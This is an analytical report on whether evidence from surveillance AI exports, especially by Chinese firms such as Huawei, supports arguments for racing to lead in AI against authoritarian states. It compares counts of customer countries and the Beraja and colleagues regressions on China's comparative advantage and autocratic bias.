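# What Evidence on Surveillance Technology Exports Says about Authoritarian AI Ambitions

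## What is claimed about authoritarian states and AI leadership?

Many governments, from settled democracies to dictatorships, buy surveillance technology abroad, including street cameras that recognise faces, police command centres, internet traffic filters and programs that break into phones. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, found in *When it Comes to Digital Authoritarianism, China is a Challenge* (2020) that at least 75 of the 176 countries he surveyed had surveillance systems based on artificial intelligence (AI). Chinese firms, led by the telecoms manufacturer Huawei, were the main suppliers, but companies from the United States, France, Britain, Germany, Spain and Israel also sold such systems.

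The heads of several American AI companies and, with a different emphasis, the US government argue that democracies should speed up AI development so that an authoritarian state does not take the lead and use it to spread or entrench authoritarian rule. They almost always mean China. This racing argument is about the future, so it cannot yet be tested directly. Surveillance exports offer a partial test of what an authoritarian state does with an advantage in AI, because they are the best-documented case so far of companies from such a state selling AI tools to other governments.

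### Tools, techniques and scores

Surveillance AI is software, chiefly for facial recognition and video analysis, that identifies or tracks people automatically. In 2018, Zimbabwe's government ordered a national database from the Chinese company CloudWalk, along with recognition systems at airports, railways and bus stations. The deal appears in *The Dangers of the Global Spread of China's Digital Authoritarianism* (2023), testimony to a US congressional commission from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A safe city platform, to use Huawei's name, is a police system that connects cameras, databases and analysis software in a command centre. Huawei has worked with the Saudi government on these platforms. Deep packet inspection equipment examines internet traffic as it passes, so an operator can, for example, block one messaging app across a country and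 leave everything else running. Commercial spyware, such as Pegasus from the Israeli firm NSO Group, is software that companies sell to governments to secretly read and track a person's phone or computer.

Feldstein's count includes countries that have such a system, whether or not they abuse it. He expects democracies with a strong rule of law to abuse it far less often.

Digital repression is the use of digital tools to monitor, censor, disrupt or punish political opponents. Feldstein divides it into six techniques. Surveillance includes using cameras to pick out a protester's face in a crowd. Censorship often relies more on law than on software, as in Thailand, where the authorities have used libel and defamation statutes against dissent. Social manipulation and harassment includes using many paid accounts to abuse a journalist. A cyber attack can involve a security service planting spyware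 on an activist's laptop, which is also surveillance. An internet shutdown cuts off a whole population, for example during an election. Targeted persecution of online users means jailing someone for a post.

Feldstein judged that surveillance was the only form of digital repression in which China had outsized influence abroad. A government needs no Chinese supplier to shut down a network or prosecute a blogger, and most companies selling hacking tools were based in rich democracies. The export record therefore covers one part of digital repression, though AI matters most in that part.

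To study whether exports go to autocracies, researchers also need a measure of regime type, a country's place on a scale from autocracy to democracy. Many of the scores come from two datasets, Polity and V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy). Polity rates countries from −10 to +10 on how they choose their leaders, what limits those leaders and who may compete for power. Saudi Arabia, a hereditary monarchy, has long been rated −10. V-Dem, which the University of Gothenburg hosts, combines thousands of country experts' answers about elections, courts, media and civil liberties into indices from 0 to 1. Much of the difficulty is in classifying countries near the middle of the scale. Feldstein found 24 countries where Chinese firms appeared to be the main suppliers of AI surveillance, and most were hybrid regimes, which mix elections with weak checks on power. A study that sorts the world into democracies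 and autocracies has to count each of those countries as one or the other, and that choice may affect its result.

### The case for racing

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, is mostly hopeful about medicine and economic growth in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), but he is gloomier about politics. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, and some reason to fear the opposite, because autocrats rely on propaganda and surveillance and AI improves both. He proposes, as his current guess, an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. Its lead would give it military superiority (the stick) and benefits to share with countries that backed its strategy to promote democracy (the carrot). Adversaries would grow increasingly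 isolated until accepting the same bargain became their better option. Amodei calls the hoped-for result an "eternal 1991".

By 2026 Amodei was giving the danger much more attention. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asks what a government could do with a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for a huge number of AI systems that outperform human experts. Dictators today depend on people to carry out their orders, and he argues that AI systems would not refuse as people sometimes do. An AI with access to a country's communications could list everyone who disagrees with the government, even those who have never said so openly. Abroad, a military with such systems would outsmart any country that lacked them.

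Amodei argues that other countries could defend themselves only with AI about as good as the attacker's. He worries that whoever leads in AI might gain a permanent lead, since each generation of AI helps to design the next. A stalemate also worries him, because several blocs could hold one another off while each still crushed dissent at home.

Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) first among his worries, ahead of democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies themselves. China is strong in AI, autocratic, and already runs a surveillance state. Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome there and in "other autocratic states to whom the CCP exports surveillance technology", a claim that connects the racing argument to the export trade.

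Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the military version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He draws on the Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years won the ground war in 100 hours, even though Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 dead and over 3,000 tanks for Iraq. He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest people, would compress a century of military research into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. If progress were fast enough, a lead of months might suffice. At home, a dictator could use robots that never mutiny as police, which would remove the threat of the coups and revolts that have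 ended earlier dictatorships.

Aschenbrenner also argues that a larger lead would be safer. Democracies with a two-year lead, rather than a two-month one, could stop for six months at a dangerous moment to check that they still control their systems, without losing their lead. He thinks a treaty would collapse because each side could break out of it too easily, so he sees a comfortable lead as the main hope of building superintelligence with any caution.

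Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the Washington Post in July 2024 that the world would get either a global AI led by the United States and its allies or an authoritarian one. "There is no third option," he wrote (quoted in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms*). He also predicted that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI would force companies to hand over user data, find new ways to spy on their own citizens, and build cyberweapons to use against other countries (excerpted by the security news site OODA Loop, 2024). Those are serious harms, but they do not include transferring a political system to another country.

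OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that American-led AI should prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". Two months later, in announcing a programme to build data centres with foreign governments, OpenAI (2025) gave examples of what it meant by "democratic AI": people are free to choose how they work with AI and direct it, governments do not use it to amass control, and companies compete in a free market. OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) makes the case for democratic AI to Europeans by analogy with the international financial system, which it credits with spreading democratic values along with prosperity.

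The Trump administration made a commercial version of the argument. *America's AI Action Plan*, of July 2025, begins from a "race to achieve global dominance". In the full text, published by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration proposes to export American hardware, models, software, applications and standards as a package to every country willing to join its AI alliance, because countries that America fails to supply would turn to its rivals. It also promises to "counter authoritarian influence" in international bodies, where it accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The export passage requires deals to meet American security standards but sets no condition on how the buyer governs. Chatham House states its conclusion about the plan in the title of *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025).

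These claims continued in 2026. In July, according to Stan (2026) in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, Altman again described the contest as one between democracies and authoritarians, while Anthropic pressed for tighter controls on chip exports. In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments towards a slowdown. This immediately raised the question of China, which appears in the title of the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Donald Trump's posts that week about who wins the race. Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?*, a critical reply, that Amodei still held that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world.

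"Leadership" has two senses in these texts. Amodei and Aschenbrenner mean having the most capable AI systems. The other sense is market share, which the Action Plan's export programme aims for. OpenAI's March 2025 submission, quoted in The Washington Times (2025), also urged that America be "winning diffusion" so that as much of the world as possible builds on democratic AI.

Spreading a country's technology abroad can conflict with keeping its lead in AI. Amodei rejects the idea of selling chips to China to spread American technology, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then bragging that Boeing made the casings. Surveillance exports are also limited evidence of who leads in AI, because Chinese firms could sell most of the world's police cameras while American laboratories kept the best models.

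### Five premises

Taken apart, the racing argument has five premises:

- INTENT: the rival government wants to spread its political system.
- MEANS: AI leadership would let it do so.
- EFFECT: the countries on the receiving end would become more authoritarian.
- CONTRAST: a lead by democracies would prevent this.
- REMEDY: racing secures that lead at an acceptable cost.

Proponents of INTENT give it surprisingly little direct support. Aschenbrenner says he does not know the CCP's intentions. He points instead to its record: a million Uyghurs in camps, the crushing of Hong Kong, mass surveillance, the aim of taking a free neighbour by force, and an explicit wish for a China-centred world order. He grants that a CCP with superintelligence might leave other countries alone, but he does not want to rely on that. Amodei also reasons more from capability and past conduct than from declared aims.

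In this form, the argument resembles the case for buying insurance. Let *p* be the chance that a Chinese lead would spread or entrench authoritarian rule and that racing would prevent it. Let *L* be the loss if it happened, and *C* the total expense and harm of racing, including any added risk of losing control of AI. Racing is worthwhile if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is permanent dictatorship, even a modest *p* may be enough. But racing could also lead to catastrophe, which would raise *C*, so the size of *p* still matters. Of the three quantities, *p* is the one that evidence from exports can help estimate.

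MEANS covers two routes, force and supply. A state with the decisive military advantage Aschenbrenner describes would not need anyone to buy its technology, and a record of camera sales has almost no bearing on whether such an advantage is possible. Bauschard questions how a marginal edge on a frontier model would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics would stop mattering. Exports are direct evidence about the supply route, in which foreign governments come to depend on the leader's technology and adopt its political uses.

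The claimed effect is also ambiguous. "More authoritarian" could mean that a democracy becomes an autocracy, or that an existing autocracy becomes harder to remove. Amodei's remark about China's customers concerns states that are already autocratic, so he fears entrenchment. Finding no democracies that collapsed after buying Chinese cameras would therefore not count against his claim.

CONTRAST holds only if it matters who is ahead. It would fail if firms in democracies sold the same tools to the same governments, or if a buyer whose first supplier withdrew switched to another, which is called replacement. Feldstein's evidence on this is mixed. He thought many of the 24 countries that relied mainly on Chinese firms could not have obtained advanced surveillance without them. But Saudi Arabia got its safe cities from Huawei, mass surveillance systems from the British arms maker BAE, facial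 recognition cameras from Japan's NEC, and cloud servers from Google and Microsoft. CONTRAST would also fail if democratic governments turned AI on their own citizens. Amodei warns that these tools would need so few people to run them that a government might get around the safeguards that now restrain its army and intelligence services, and that those safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

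REMEDY is the premise that export evidence is least able to test, and Aschenbrenner's own reasoning gives a reason to doubt it. He most fears a tight race in which both sides drop all caution, and American acceleration could bring that about if it provoked China to accelerate too. Bauschard raises this concern by asking how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Aschenbrenner would answer that the lead must be large and well guarded. He expects China to build power plants and data centres faster than the United States and to steal the algorithms it lacks, so without far better security at the laboratories, American acceleration would mostly help China.

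If INTENT is false, MEANS and EFFECT would still hold in part, because companies that sell for profit could entrench dictators without anybody in Beijing having planned it. But the natural response might then be a rule about sales. Feldstein recommended such a rule, with restrictions on both democratic and autocratic suppliers.

### Four things called "exporting authoritarianism"

Disputes about INTENT often go wrong because people use one phrase for four different activities. The most drastic is imposing a system on people who do not want it, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe after 1945. Aschenbrenner means this when he writes about dictators who impose their will on other countries.

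A state promotes its model through persuasion. CNAS describes Chinese training sessions and seminars on internet policy with more than thirty countries, and an academy in southern China that has taught over 400 South-East Asian officials subjects such as how to "guide public opinion" online. Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam passed restrictive media or cybersecurity laws soon after such contacts, and Zimbabwe adopted a law modelled on China's in 2021. The timing suggests that the contacts may have influenced the laws, but governments that already wanted such laws would also be the most likely to send officials to the seminars. Imposing a model and promoting one both count as autocracy promotion, meaning deliberate action by one state to make or keep another authoritarian.

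A company can sell surveillance tools to any buyer without having a political aim. The political scientist Jessica Weiss, whom Feldstein quotes, argues that the spread of these systems is distinct from an effort to remake other governments in China's image, and that how governments use them depends on local politics. Elizabeth Economy, a China specialist, disagrees and sees an attempt to export a "variant of authoritarian capitalism". In 2020, Feldstein leaned towards Weiss's view, finding China's conduct more opportunistic than systematic.

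Finally, a government may act abroad to protect its own regime. In 2018 Le Monde reported that data was being sent every night from the African Union's Chinese-financed headquarters in Ethiopia to servers in Shanghai. Beijing denied the report. TikTok, the Chinese-owned video platform, instructed moderators to remove material on Tibetan and Taiwanese independence and on Tiananmen, according to leaked guidelines. CNAS cites both cases as evidence that China's model is spreading. They fit self-protection better, since neither requires the foreign country to change how it governs itself.

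Each activity should leave a different trace in the export data.

| Activity | Likely buyers | Terms of sale | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposing a system | Countries under the exporter's military or economic control, whether or not they wanted the equipment | Deliveries come after occupation or threats, and buyers cannot switch supplier | Institutions come to match the exporter's, and democracy scores fall even where they had been high |
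| Promoting a model | Governments that could go either way, weak democracies above all | Cheaper state loans for surveillance than for other goods, with training and draft laws attached | Laws copy the exporter's, and scores fall further than in similar countries that bought elsewhere |
| Selling tools to any buyer | Democracies and autocracies alike, according to income, crime, city growth and price | Ordinary commercial terms, as for the firm's other products | No common direction; results depend on the buyer's own politics |
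| Protecting one's own regime abroad | Places with exiles, critics or useful secrets, whatever their regime type | Hidden access or data sent home, sometimes at a generous price | Buyers' scores need not move, but criticism of the exporter becomes rarer or riskier |

Promotion and ordinary selling are the hardest to tell apart. Autocrats may want more surveillance than elected governments do, so even a seller with no political aims would end up with autocratic customers. Researchers call the buyer's reasons pull factors and the exporter's reasons push factors, and a list of customers reflects both without separating them.

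One way to begin separating the influence of buyers from that of sellers is to measure autocratic bias, which is how much more readily an exporter sells surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies, compared with its sales of other advanced technologies. Suppose autocracies and weak democracies took 60 per cent of a country's surveillance AI exports. If they also took 60 per cent of its other high-technology exports, there would be no bias, because the figure would reflect the country's general trade pattern. If they took only 40 per cent of the other exports, there would be a bias, but it might still come from buyers' demand. The same calculation is therefore needed for a second exporter. If both China and the United States showed the bias, that would suggest the buyers were the cause. A bias in China's sales alone would suggest the sellers were, though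 it could mean either that Beijing courts autocrats or that American firms and regulators turn them away.

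## Who sells surveillance technology, and how is the trade counted?

Measuring autocratic bias requires a list of who sold what to whom, which customs records do not provide. The economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues note in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* that United Nations trade statistics have no product code for AI. Researchers therefore piece the trade together from news reports, company websites and government documents, and each team decides what counts as a sale.

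### Eighteen countries or more than a hundred

Estimates of how many countries use Chinese surveillance technology differ more than fivefold. In 2018 Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political freedom, counted 18. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) counted 43 in April 2019, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, listed 52 later that year in *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*. *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, by the political scientist Greitens (2020), compares these figures with her own count of at least 80. In its 2018 annual report, Huawei claimed safe cities in more than 100 countries and regions.

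| Who counted | Countries | Whose technology | What put a country on the list | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House | 18 | Any Chinese company | A purchase of monitoring technology or facial recognition, among 65 countries surveyed | From January 2017 to 2018 |
| ASPI | 43 | A chosen group of large Chinese technology companies | A surveillance entry on ASPI's map of their work abroad | To April 2019 |
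| CSIS | 52 | Huawei | Any agreement for a safe city or for one of its parts | To September 2019 |
| Greitens | At least 80 | Any Chinese company | A police platform that combines data and supports a command centre | 2008 to 2019 |
| Huawei | More than 100 | Huawei | The company's own claim, without a list | To 2018 |

Freedom House's total is low mostly because its survey covered few countries over a short time. It included 65 countries, chosen to represent different regions and regime types (Shahbaz, *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism*, 2018). It counted only purchases since January 2017 (Internet Society, *Internet Freedom Declines Again, with ‘Polarized Echo Chambers’ Aiding Censorship Efforts*, 2018), so a country that had installed a Chinese system in 2015 and bought nothing since would not appear.

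Greitens had the strictest rule about products but still got the highest total of any outside researcher, evidently because her search was broader. She counted a city only if it had a platform that drew on sources such as criminal records, number-plate readers and networked cameras. Buying cameras from Hikvision, China's largest camera maker, was not enough. But she included every Chinese supplier, went back to 2008, and had a team reading sources in English, French, Spanish and Chinese.

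CSIS looked only for Huawei agreements, but it defined them broadly. Its 73 agreements include memoranda of understanding, which may lead to nothing, and deals between Huawei and private firms. One agreement might cover a whole country or a single commercial development. CSIS left out public Wi-Fi, traffic management and online government services unless they came with security products. It later counted Huawei's cloud and e-government business separately and found 70 agreements in 41 countries, according to Axios' *Huawei's cloud services find government buyers* (2021).

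ASPI started with a database of companies rather than of surveillance sales. *Mapping China's Tech Giants* (2021) describes the database, which tracks large Chinese firms in fields as different as e-commerce and biotechnology. In November 2019, seven months after the count of 43 countries, ASPI added new data, and its map showed 295 "surveillance relationships" in 96 countries, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The same map showed only 115 smart city or public security projects. Another 53 countries are unlikely to have become customers in seven months, so most of the increase probably came from the new data rather than new sales.

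Nobody outside Huawei can check its figure. Greitens asked the company for a list of the countries, and it declined. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, by the political scientists Carter and Carter, cites estimates of 230 cities for 2018 and 700 for 2019, an increase that looks more like the result of a change in counting than of a year of construction. Greitens notes that Chinese firms have reason to exaggerate their popularity, and she places the true number between the company's claim and the think tanks' totals. Her own count of 80 countries is the most useful of the five for police surveillance, because every country on her list has adopted roughly the same kind of system.

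### Feldstein's index

All five counts cover only Chinese technology, so they cannot show China's share of the trade. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein 2019), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, covers suppliers from all countries. Its index is the source of Feldstein's figure of 75 countries out of 176. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, and Huawei alone supplied at least 50. American companies supplied 32, led by IBM with 11, Palantir with nine and Cisco with six. The Japanese company NEC, the largest supplier outside China, supplied 14.

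Since 63 and 32 add up to 95, at least 20 of the 75 countries must have had both Chinese and American systems. Greitens also describes reports of cities that combine Chinese and Western products in different layers of one platform. It is therefore often wrong to speak of a country as having a single supplier.

Feldstein had one full-time researcher and some volunteers. They went through public material country by country and graded the sources, from major international newspapers down to blogs. They used blogs only when several other sources agreed. They left eight countries, including Belarus and Hungary, off the list because the evidence was anecdotal. The index records whether a government has facial recognition, a safe city platform or "smart policing" software (for example, software that predicts where crimes will happen). It doesn't record how much of the technology a government has,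 so a country with one modest system counts the same as China.

Feldstein found Chinese AI surveillance in 47 of Freedom House's 65 countries, up from the 18 Freedom House had counted a year earlier, and took this as a sign of rapid growth. Some of the increase surely was growth, but he counted systems documented as far back as 2012, while Freedom House had counted recent purchases. The two numbers would have differed even if nobody had bought anything in between.

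The *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) found AI surveillance in 97 of 179 countries. Facial recognition in public places was the most common type, found in 78 countries, followed by smart policing in 69, smart or safe cities in 64 and social media surveillance in 38. Comparing these figures with the 2019 index overstates the growth a little, because that index had no separate category for social media, although the 2022 index also left out automated border gates at airports. Feldstein's *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* reports that Chinese technology was by then in use in more than 80 countries, and that two Chinese companies, Hikvision and Dahua, had nearly 40 per cent of the world market for surveillance cameras.

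*Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, published by the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, made the sharpest criticism of the 2019 index. It argued that Feldstein had badly understated how widely companies sold AI cameras. Hikvision had made AI a standard part of its range and sold it in almost every country. Anyone in the United States could order online the same model of facial recognition camera that Hikvision had installed in Xinjiang, where China has detained Uyghurs en masse. Feldstein replied that he was interested in governments using the technology at scale, such as a thousand cameras linked to an operations centre in a capital city, rather than a few cameras in a police station.

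That is a fair answer on availability, but IPVM's other complaints are harder to dismiss. Some of the evidence concerned ordinary cameras without AI, including 2009 installations by the Swedish firm Axis, and Feldstein removed these entries. IPVM also objected to ranking companies by the number of countries where researchers had found them. It argued that Huawei and IBM ranked highly largely because they had documented their city projects better than other companies. SenseTime, then the world's most valuable AI start-up, appeared as a key company only in Mongolia, although it had a large business in Singapore. Huawei's presence in 50 countries is good evidence that it sells widely, but it does not prove that Huawei outsells Hikvision.

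### From countries to deals

Beraja and colleagues wanted to know how often each country sold to each other country, and when. They built the largest dataset so far in three steps:

1. They took the bibliography of Feldstein's 2019 index, about 1,300 citations, and had a program collect the text of each source. Language software then picked out the selling and buying countries, the company, the year and whether the deal was for a smart city. Research assistants checked the results and confirmed 313 citations as real deals.
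2. They searched the website of every company in Feldstein's report, along with news coverage of it. This gave 15,351 further sources, which they processed in the same way, and brought the total to 1,377 deals.
3. Feldstein had been looking for surveillance states, so his choice of companies might have been skewed. The team therefore repeated the search for surveillance AI companies in Capital IQ, a financial database that listed 2,878 of them. That added 259 deals.

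The final dataset has 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. To check for missed deals, the team read all 206 Google sources that the software had rejected and found only two real deals.

China made 250 of these deals (15 per cent) and the United States 215 (13 per cent). Companies from 34 other countries made almost three-quarters of the sales. In smart city deals alone, China led with 158, followed by Germany with 124. China's lead over the United States is larger when measured by the number of customer countries. Among the world's 100 biggest economies, China sold to 83 and the United States to 57.

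The team defines deals broadly. Its entries include Huawei's safe city in Laos in 2015, the German firm Bosch's security equipment for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, and Israeli software that helped Brazil's federal police seize drug traffickers' assets. Unlike Feldstein, the team also included sales to private businesses, reasoning that these often act as government contractors. It reran its main tests on smart city deals alone, where governments are clearly the buyers, and got similar results.

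### China's comparative advantage

A big economy sells a lot of most things, so 250 deals might only reflect China's size. Beraja and colleagues therefore asked whether China is unusually strong in surveillance AI compared with its other advanced exports, such as robotics and genomics products. This is what economists call a comparative advantage. Their main equation, slightly simplified, is:

link = β₀ + β₁ × China + β₂ × AI + β₃ × (China × AI) + controls

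The left side is 1 if one country sold a technology to another and 0 otherwise. "China" is 1 when the seller is Chinese, and "AI" is 1 when the technology is surveillance AI. The controls include the size of both economies and the distance between them. β₁ measures whether China sells other advanced technologies to more countries than expected, and it was close to zero. β₃ measures how much more likely China is to sell surveillance AI to another country than that general record would predict. It was 0.474, or 47.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 3 points.

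Suppose China and a typical exporter each sold robots to 50 out of 100 countries, but the typical exporter sold surveillance AI to only 10 and China sold it to 57. The typical exporter would be 40 points weaker in surveillance AI than in robots, and China would be 7 points stronger. The difference, 47 points, is β₃. When the team put each other exporter in China's place, none had a figure close to China's. The United States, which ranked second by number of deals, had a figure more than 10 points lower.

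One weakness of the comparison is that its data come from different kinds of sources. Figures for robots and the other goods come from customs data, which record shipments whether or not anyone announces them. Surveillance AI deals enter the dataset only if somebody wrote about them. If Chinese companies publicise their sales more than others do, some of the 47 points reflect publicity. The team reduces the mismatch by asking only whether two countries traded at all, not how much, but this still misses countries whose purchases nobody announced.

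The reasons for China's advantage are less certain than the advantage itself. The government made AI a national priority and subsidised AI companies generously. Beraja and colleagues put particular weight on demand at home. A police department that orders a facial recognition system pays the company and often gives it access to government data, such as video from street cameras. The company uses the data to train better software for new products, which it can then sell abroad. In earlier research, the same economists found that Chinese firms became more likely to export after winning such police contracts. The home market is very large. Carter and Carter report that China's Sky Net programme had 176 million cameras in 2017 and planned 626 million by 2020.

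Local police forces bought some of this equipment to suppress unrest. If the explanation is right, part of China's advantage comes from authoritarian rule, since few democracies could give their companies as many orders or as much data. Whether the exports go to similar governments is a separate question.

### Huawei's projects in the AidData records

Carter and Carter used a different source, which gives the value of projects as well as their number. AidData, a research group at William & Mary, an American university, tracks money that Chinese state bodies spend abroad. Its staff search official sources country by country, then a database of about 33,000 media outlets in 28 languages, as AidData's *Tracking Underreported Financial Flows* explains. AidData's *Global Chinese Development Finance Dataset, Version 2.0* covers 13,427 projects worth $843 billion. Carter and Carter selected the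 projects involving Huawei and found 153 in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion. They studied Huawei because it was the only Chinese telecoms company whose contracts AidData had coded.

About 90 per cent of this money went to communications projects, a category that mixes ordinary phone networks with police equipment, and most of it was not spent on surveillance as such. Indonesia received $391 million, most of it a $300 million credit to its state-owned telephone company in 2009. The median project was worth only $1.2 million, a little more than the value of the 20 cameras at 10 monitoring points promised to Kampala, Uganda's capital, in 2014.

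Governments can still use a phone network to control people. Huawei's networks generally include deep packet inspection equipment, and Carter and Carter cite research that found it in 72 countries, at least 18 of which had used it to censor the internet. AidData's records are therefore more useful for studying digital repression in general than for studying cameras.

These records also miss a lot of money. AidData tracks Chinese state finance, so it probably overlooks equipment that governments buy with their own money. The largest police contracts also came after 2017. In 2018 the Philippines agreed to buy a system of 12,000 cameras for close to $400 million, almost all of it borrowed from a Chinese state bank, according to Greitens. Uganda signed a $126 million deal with Huawei for facial recognition in 2019. Together, the two deals are worth about a third of the total in the Huawei records.

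### Missing deals and missing years

The datasets are not fully independent, so an error in one can pass into the others. CSIS drew on both Feldstein's index and ASPI's map, and Beraja and colleagues began with Feldstein's bibliography. Only Feldstein and Beraja's team compared suppliers from different countries. Both found that China is the largest supplier, but because Beraja's team built on Feldstein's work, their agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would have been.

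All of these counts depend on sales being made public. American companies might keep quiet about selling to dictators, in which case the counts would understate those sales. Beraja and colleagues found press releases even for awkward sales, such as an American company's deal with Kuwait, and China still stood out when they left the United States out of the comparison. These checks address silence by American companies, but not by companies elsewhere or by spyware makers, whose business depends on secrecy.

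Chinese contracts often require secrecy too. In Mauritius, the police and the national telecoms company had to invoke confidentiality when campaigners asked about its safe city. Chinese contracts with Ecuador became public only after the Panama Papers leak of 2016. Carter and Carter point out that some countries that seem from their data to have bought nothing from Huawei probably did, which would make the effects of its technology look smaller than they are.

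Price data are even scarcer. Beraja and colleagues know the value of only about 5 per cent of the deals in their dataset, or roughly 80. Among those, the median Chinese contract was worth $22.5 million and the median contract from other countries $21.5 million. This suggests that Chinese deals are not unusually large or small, but 80 contracts are too few to work out any country's share of the market by value.

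The series are also old. The Huawei records stop in 2017, the deals dataset in 2021 and Feldstein's update in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. None of them shows who sells governments the newer AI systems that can read and summarise what people write.

The most recent figures cover only Africa. In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, published a study of smart city surveillance in 11 African countries, including Algeria, Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria. *Chinese Artificial Intelligence Surveillance in 11 African Countries* (Shinn, 2026) reports that China was by far the largest supplier and was present in all 11. The governments had spent at least $2 billion on Chinese systems, including AI-enabled cameras and control centres, according to IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa to Spy on Citizens* (2026). Nigeria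 alone had spent more than $470 million, mainly on facial and number-plate recognition, according to Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026). The total for the 11 countries is more than AidData found for Huawei in 64, which suggests that the older records leave out much of the trade.

*China's Global Loans and Grants Dataset, Version 1.0* (Parks, Escobar and colleagues, 2025) extends AidData's work to 2023, with 33,580 projects and activities in 217 countries, including rich ones. Researchers who identified the surveillance projects among them would gain six more years of evidence, including the period when the big camera contracts were signed.

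## Do China's exports go mainly to authoritarian governments?

Measured by number of deals, China's surveillance AI exports do not go mainly to authoritarian governments. Beraja and colleagues find that the deals split almost evenly between mature democracies and a combined group of autocracies and weak democracies. An even split can still reflect a preference for the combined group if other sellers deal mostly with democracies. Studies of whether China has such a preference seem to contradict one another.

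Beraja and colleagues found a bias toward autocracies in China's exports but not in America's. Greitens counted police platforms and found little correlation between how democratic a country was and whether it had adopted a Chinese one. Carter and Carter studied Huawei's projects and found that regime type made no difference once they controlled for a country's population, income and aid from China. Differences in what each team compared explain most of this disagreement, but not all of it.

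### What the average country buys

Beraja and colleagues call a country a mature democracy if it scores at least 7 on the Polity scale. They group all other countries together as autocracies and weak democracies, which this section calls "less democratic countries". Of the 100 biggest economies, 48 are mature democracies and 52 are less democratic. The table gives each group's average number of surveillance AI deals per country with foreign suppliers between 2008 and 2021, and the shares calculated from those averages.

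| | Average mature democracy | Average less democratic country |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with all foreign suppliers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| Deals with Chinese suppliers | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Deals with American suppliers | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| China's share of the deals | 9% | 26% |
| America's share of the deals | 13% | 9% |

Mature democracies import far more surveillance AI than less democratic countries, which is unsurprising, since the typical mature democracy in the sample has an economy about three times as large. Chinese suppliers account for 2.2 of the average less democratic country's 8.5 deals (26 per cent), but only 1.6 of the average mature democracy's 18.2 (9 per cent). American suppliers have a smaller share in less democratic countries (9 per cent) than in mature democracies (13 per cent). Among smart city deals alone, the Chinese shares are 22 per cent in less democratic countries and 7 per cent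 in mature democracies, and the American shares are 6 and 12 per cent.

With Chinese and American deals subtracted, the rest of the world's sales average 14.2 deals per mature democracy and 5.5 per less democratic country, a ratio of about two and a half to one. The ratio for American sellers is three to one. China is unusual because its deals are split almost evenly, with slightly fewer going to the average mature democracy than to the average less democratic country.

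The Chinese gap is small in absolute terms. Countries vary so much that the difference between 2.2 and 1.6 deals is little more than one standard error, and chance could easily produce it. The American gap, between 0.8 and 2.4 deals, is about three standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance. A researcher who looked only at Chinese sales could reasonably conclude that regime type hardly matters.

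Less democratic countries also have plenty of other suppliers. Companies from outside China made almost three-quarters of the deals in these countries, and companies from neither China nor the United States made about 65 per cent.

### How the regression measures bias

The averages don't allow for wealth, and they don't show whether China's other exports follow the same pattern. Beraja and colleagues address both problems with a variant of their equation for comparative advantage that covers Chinese exports only:

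link = β₀ + β₁ × LD + β₂ × AI + β₃ × (LD × AI) + controls

Each observation pairs one buying country with one technology. As before, the outcome is whether a sale took place, and AI marks surveillance AI. LD is 1 for a less democratic country. The controls are the buyer's distance from China and the size of its economy. Some versions also control for shared borders, colonial ties, legal systems, religion or geography.

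β₁ compares how often the two groups of countries buy China's other advanced technologies. It came out at −0.004, which is practically zero. β₂ compares surveillance AI with those other technologies among mature democracies. At −0.600, it means that a mature democracy was 60 percentage points less likely to buy surveillance AI from China than to buy another advanced Chinese technology. For less democratic countries that shortfall was only about 38 points. β₃ is the difference between the two shortfalls, 0.222 or 22.2 percentage points, and it measures China's autocratic bias.

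In a hypothetical world, 50 mature democracies and 50 less democratic countries all buy Chinese robots. If 20 of the democracies and 31 of the other countries also bought Chinese surveillance AI, the bias toward less democratic countries would be 22 percentage points, but about two in five of China's surveillance AI customers would be mature democracies.

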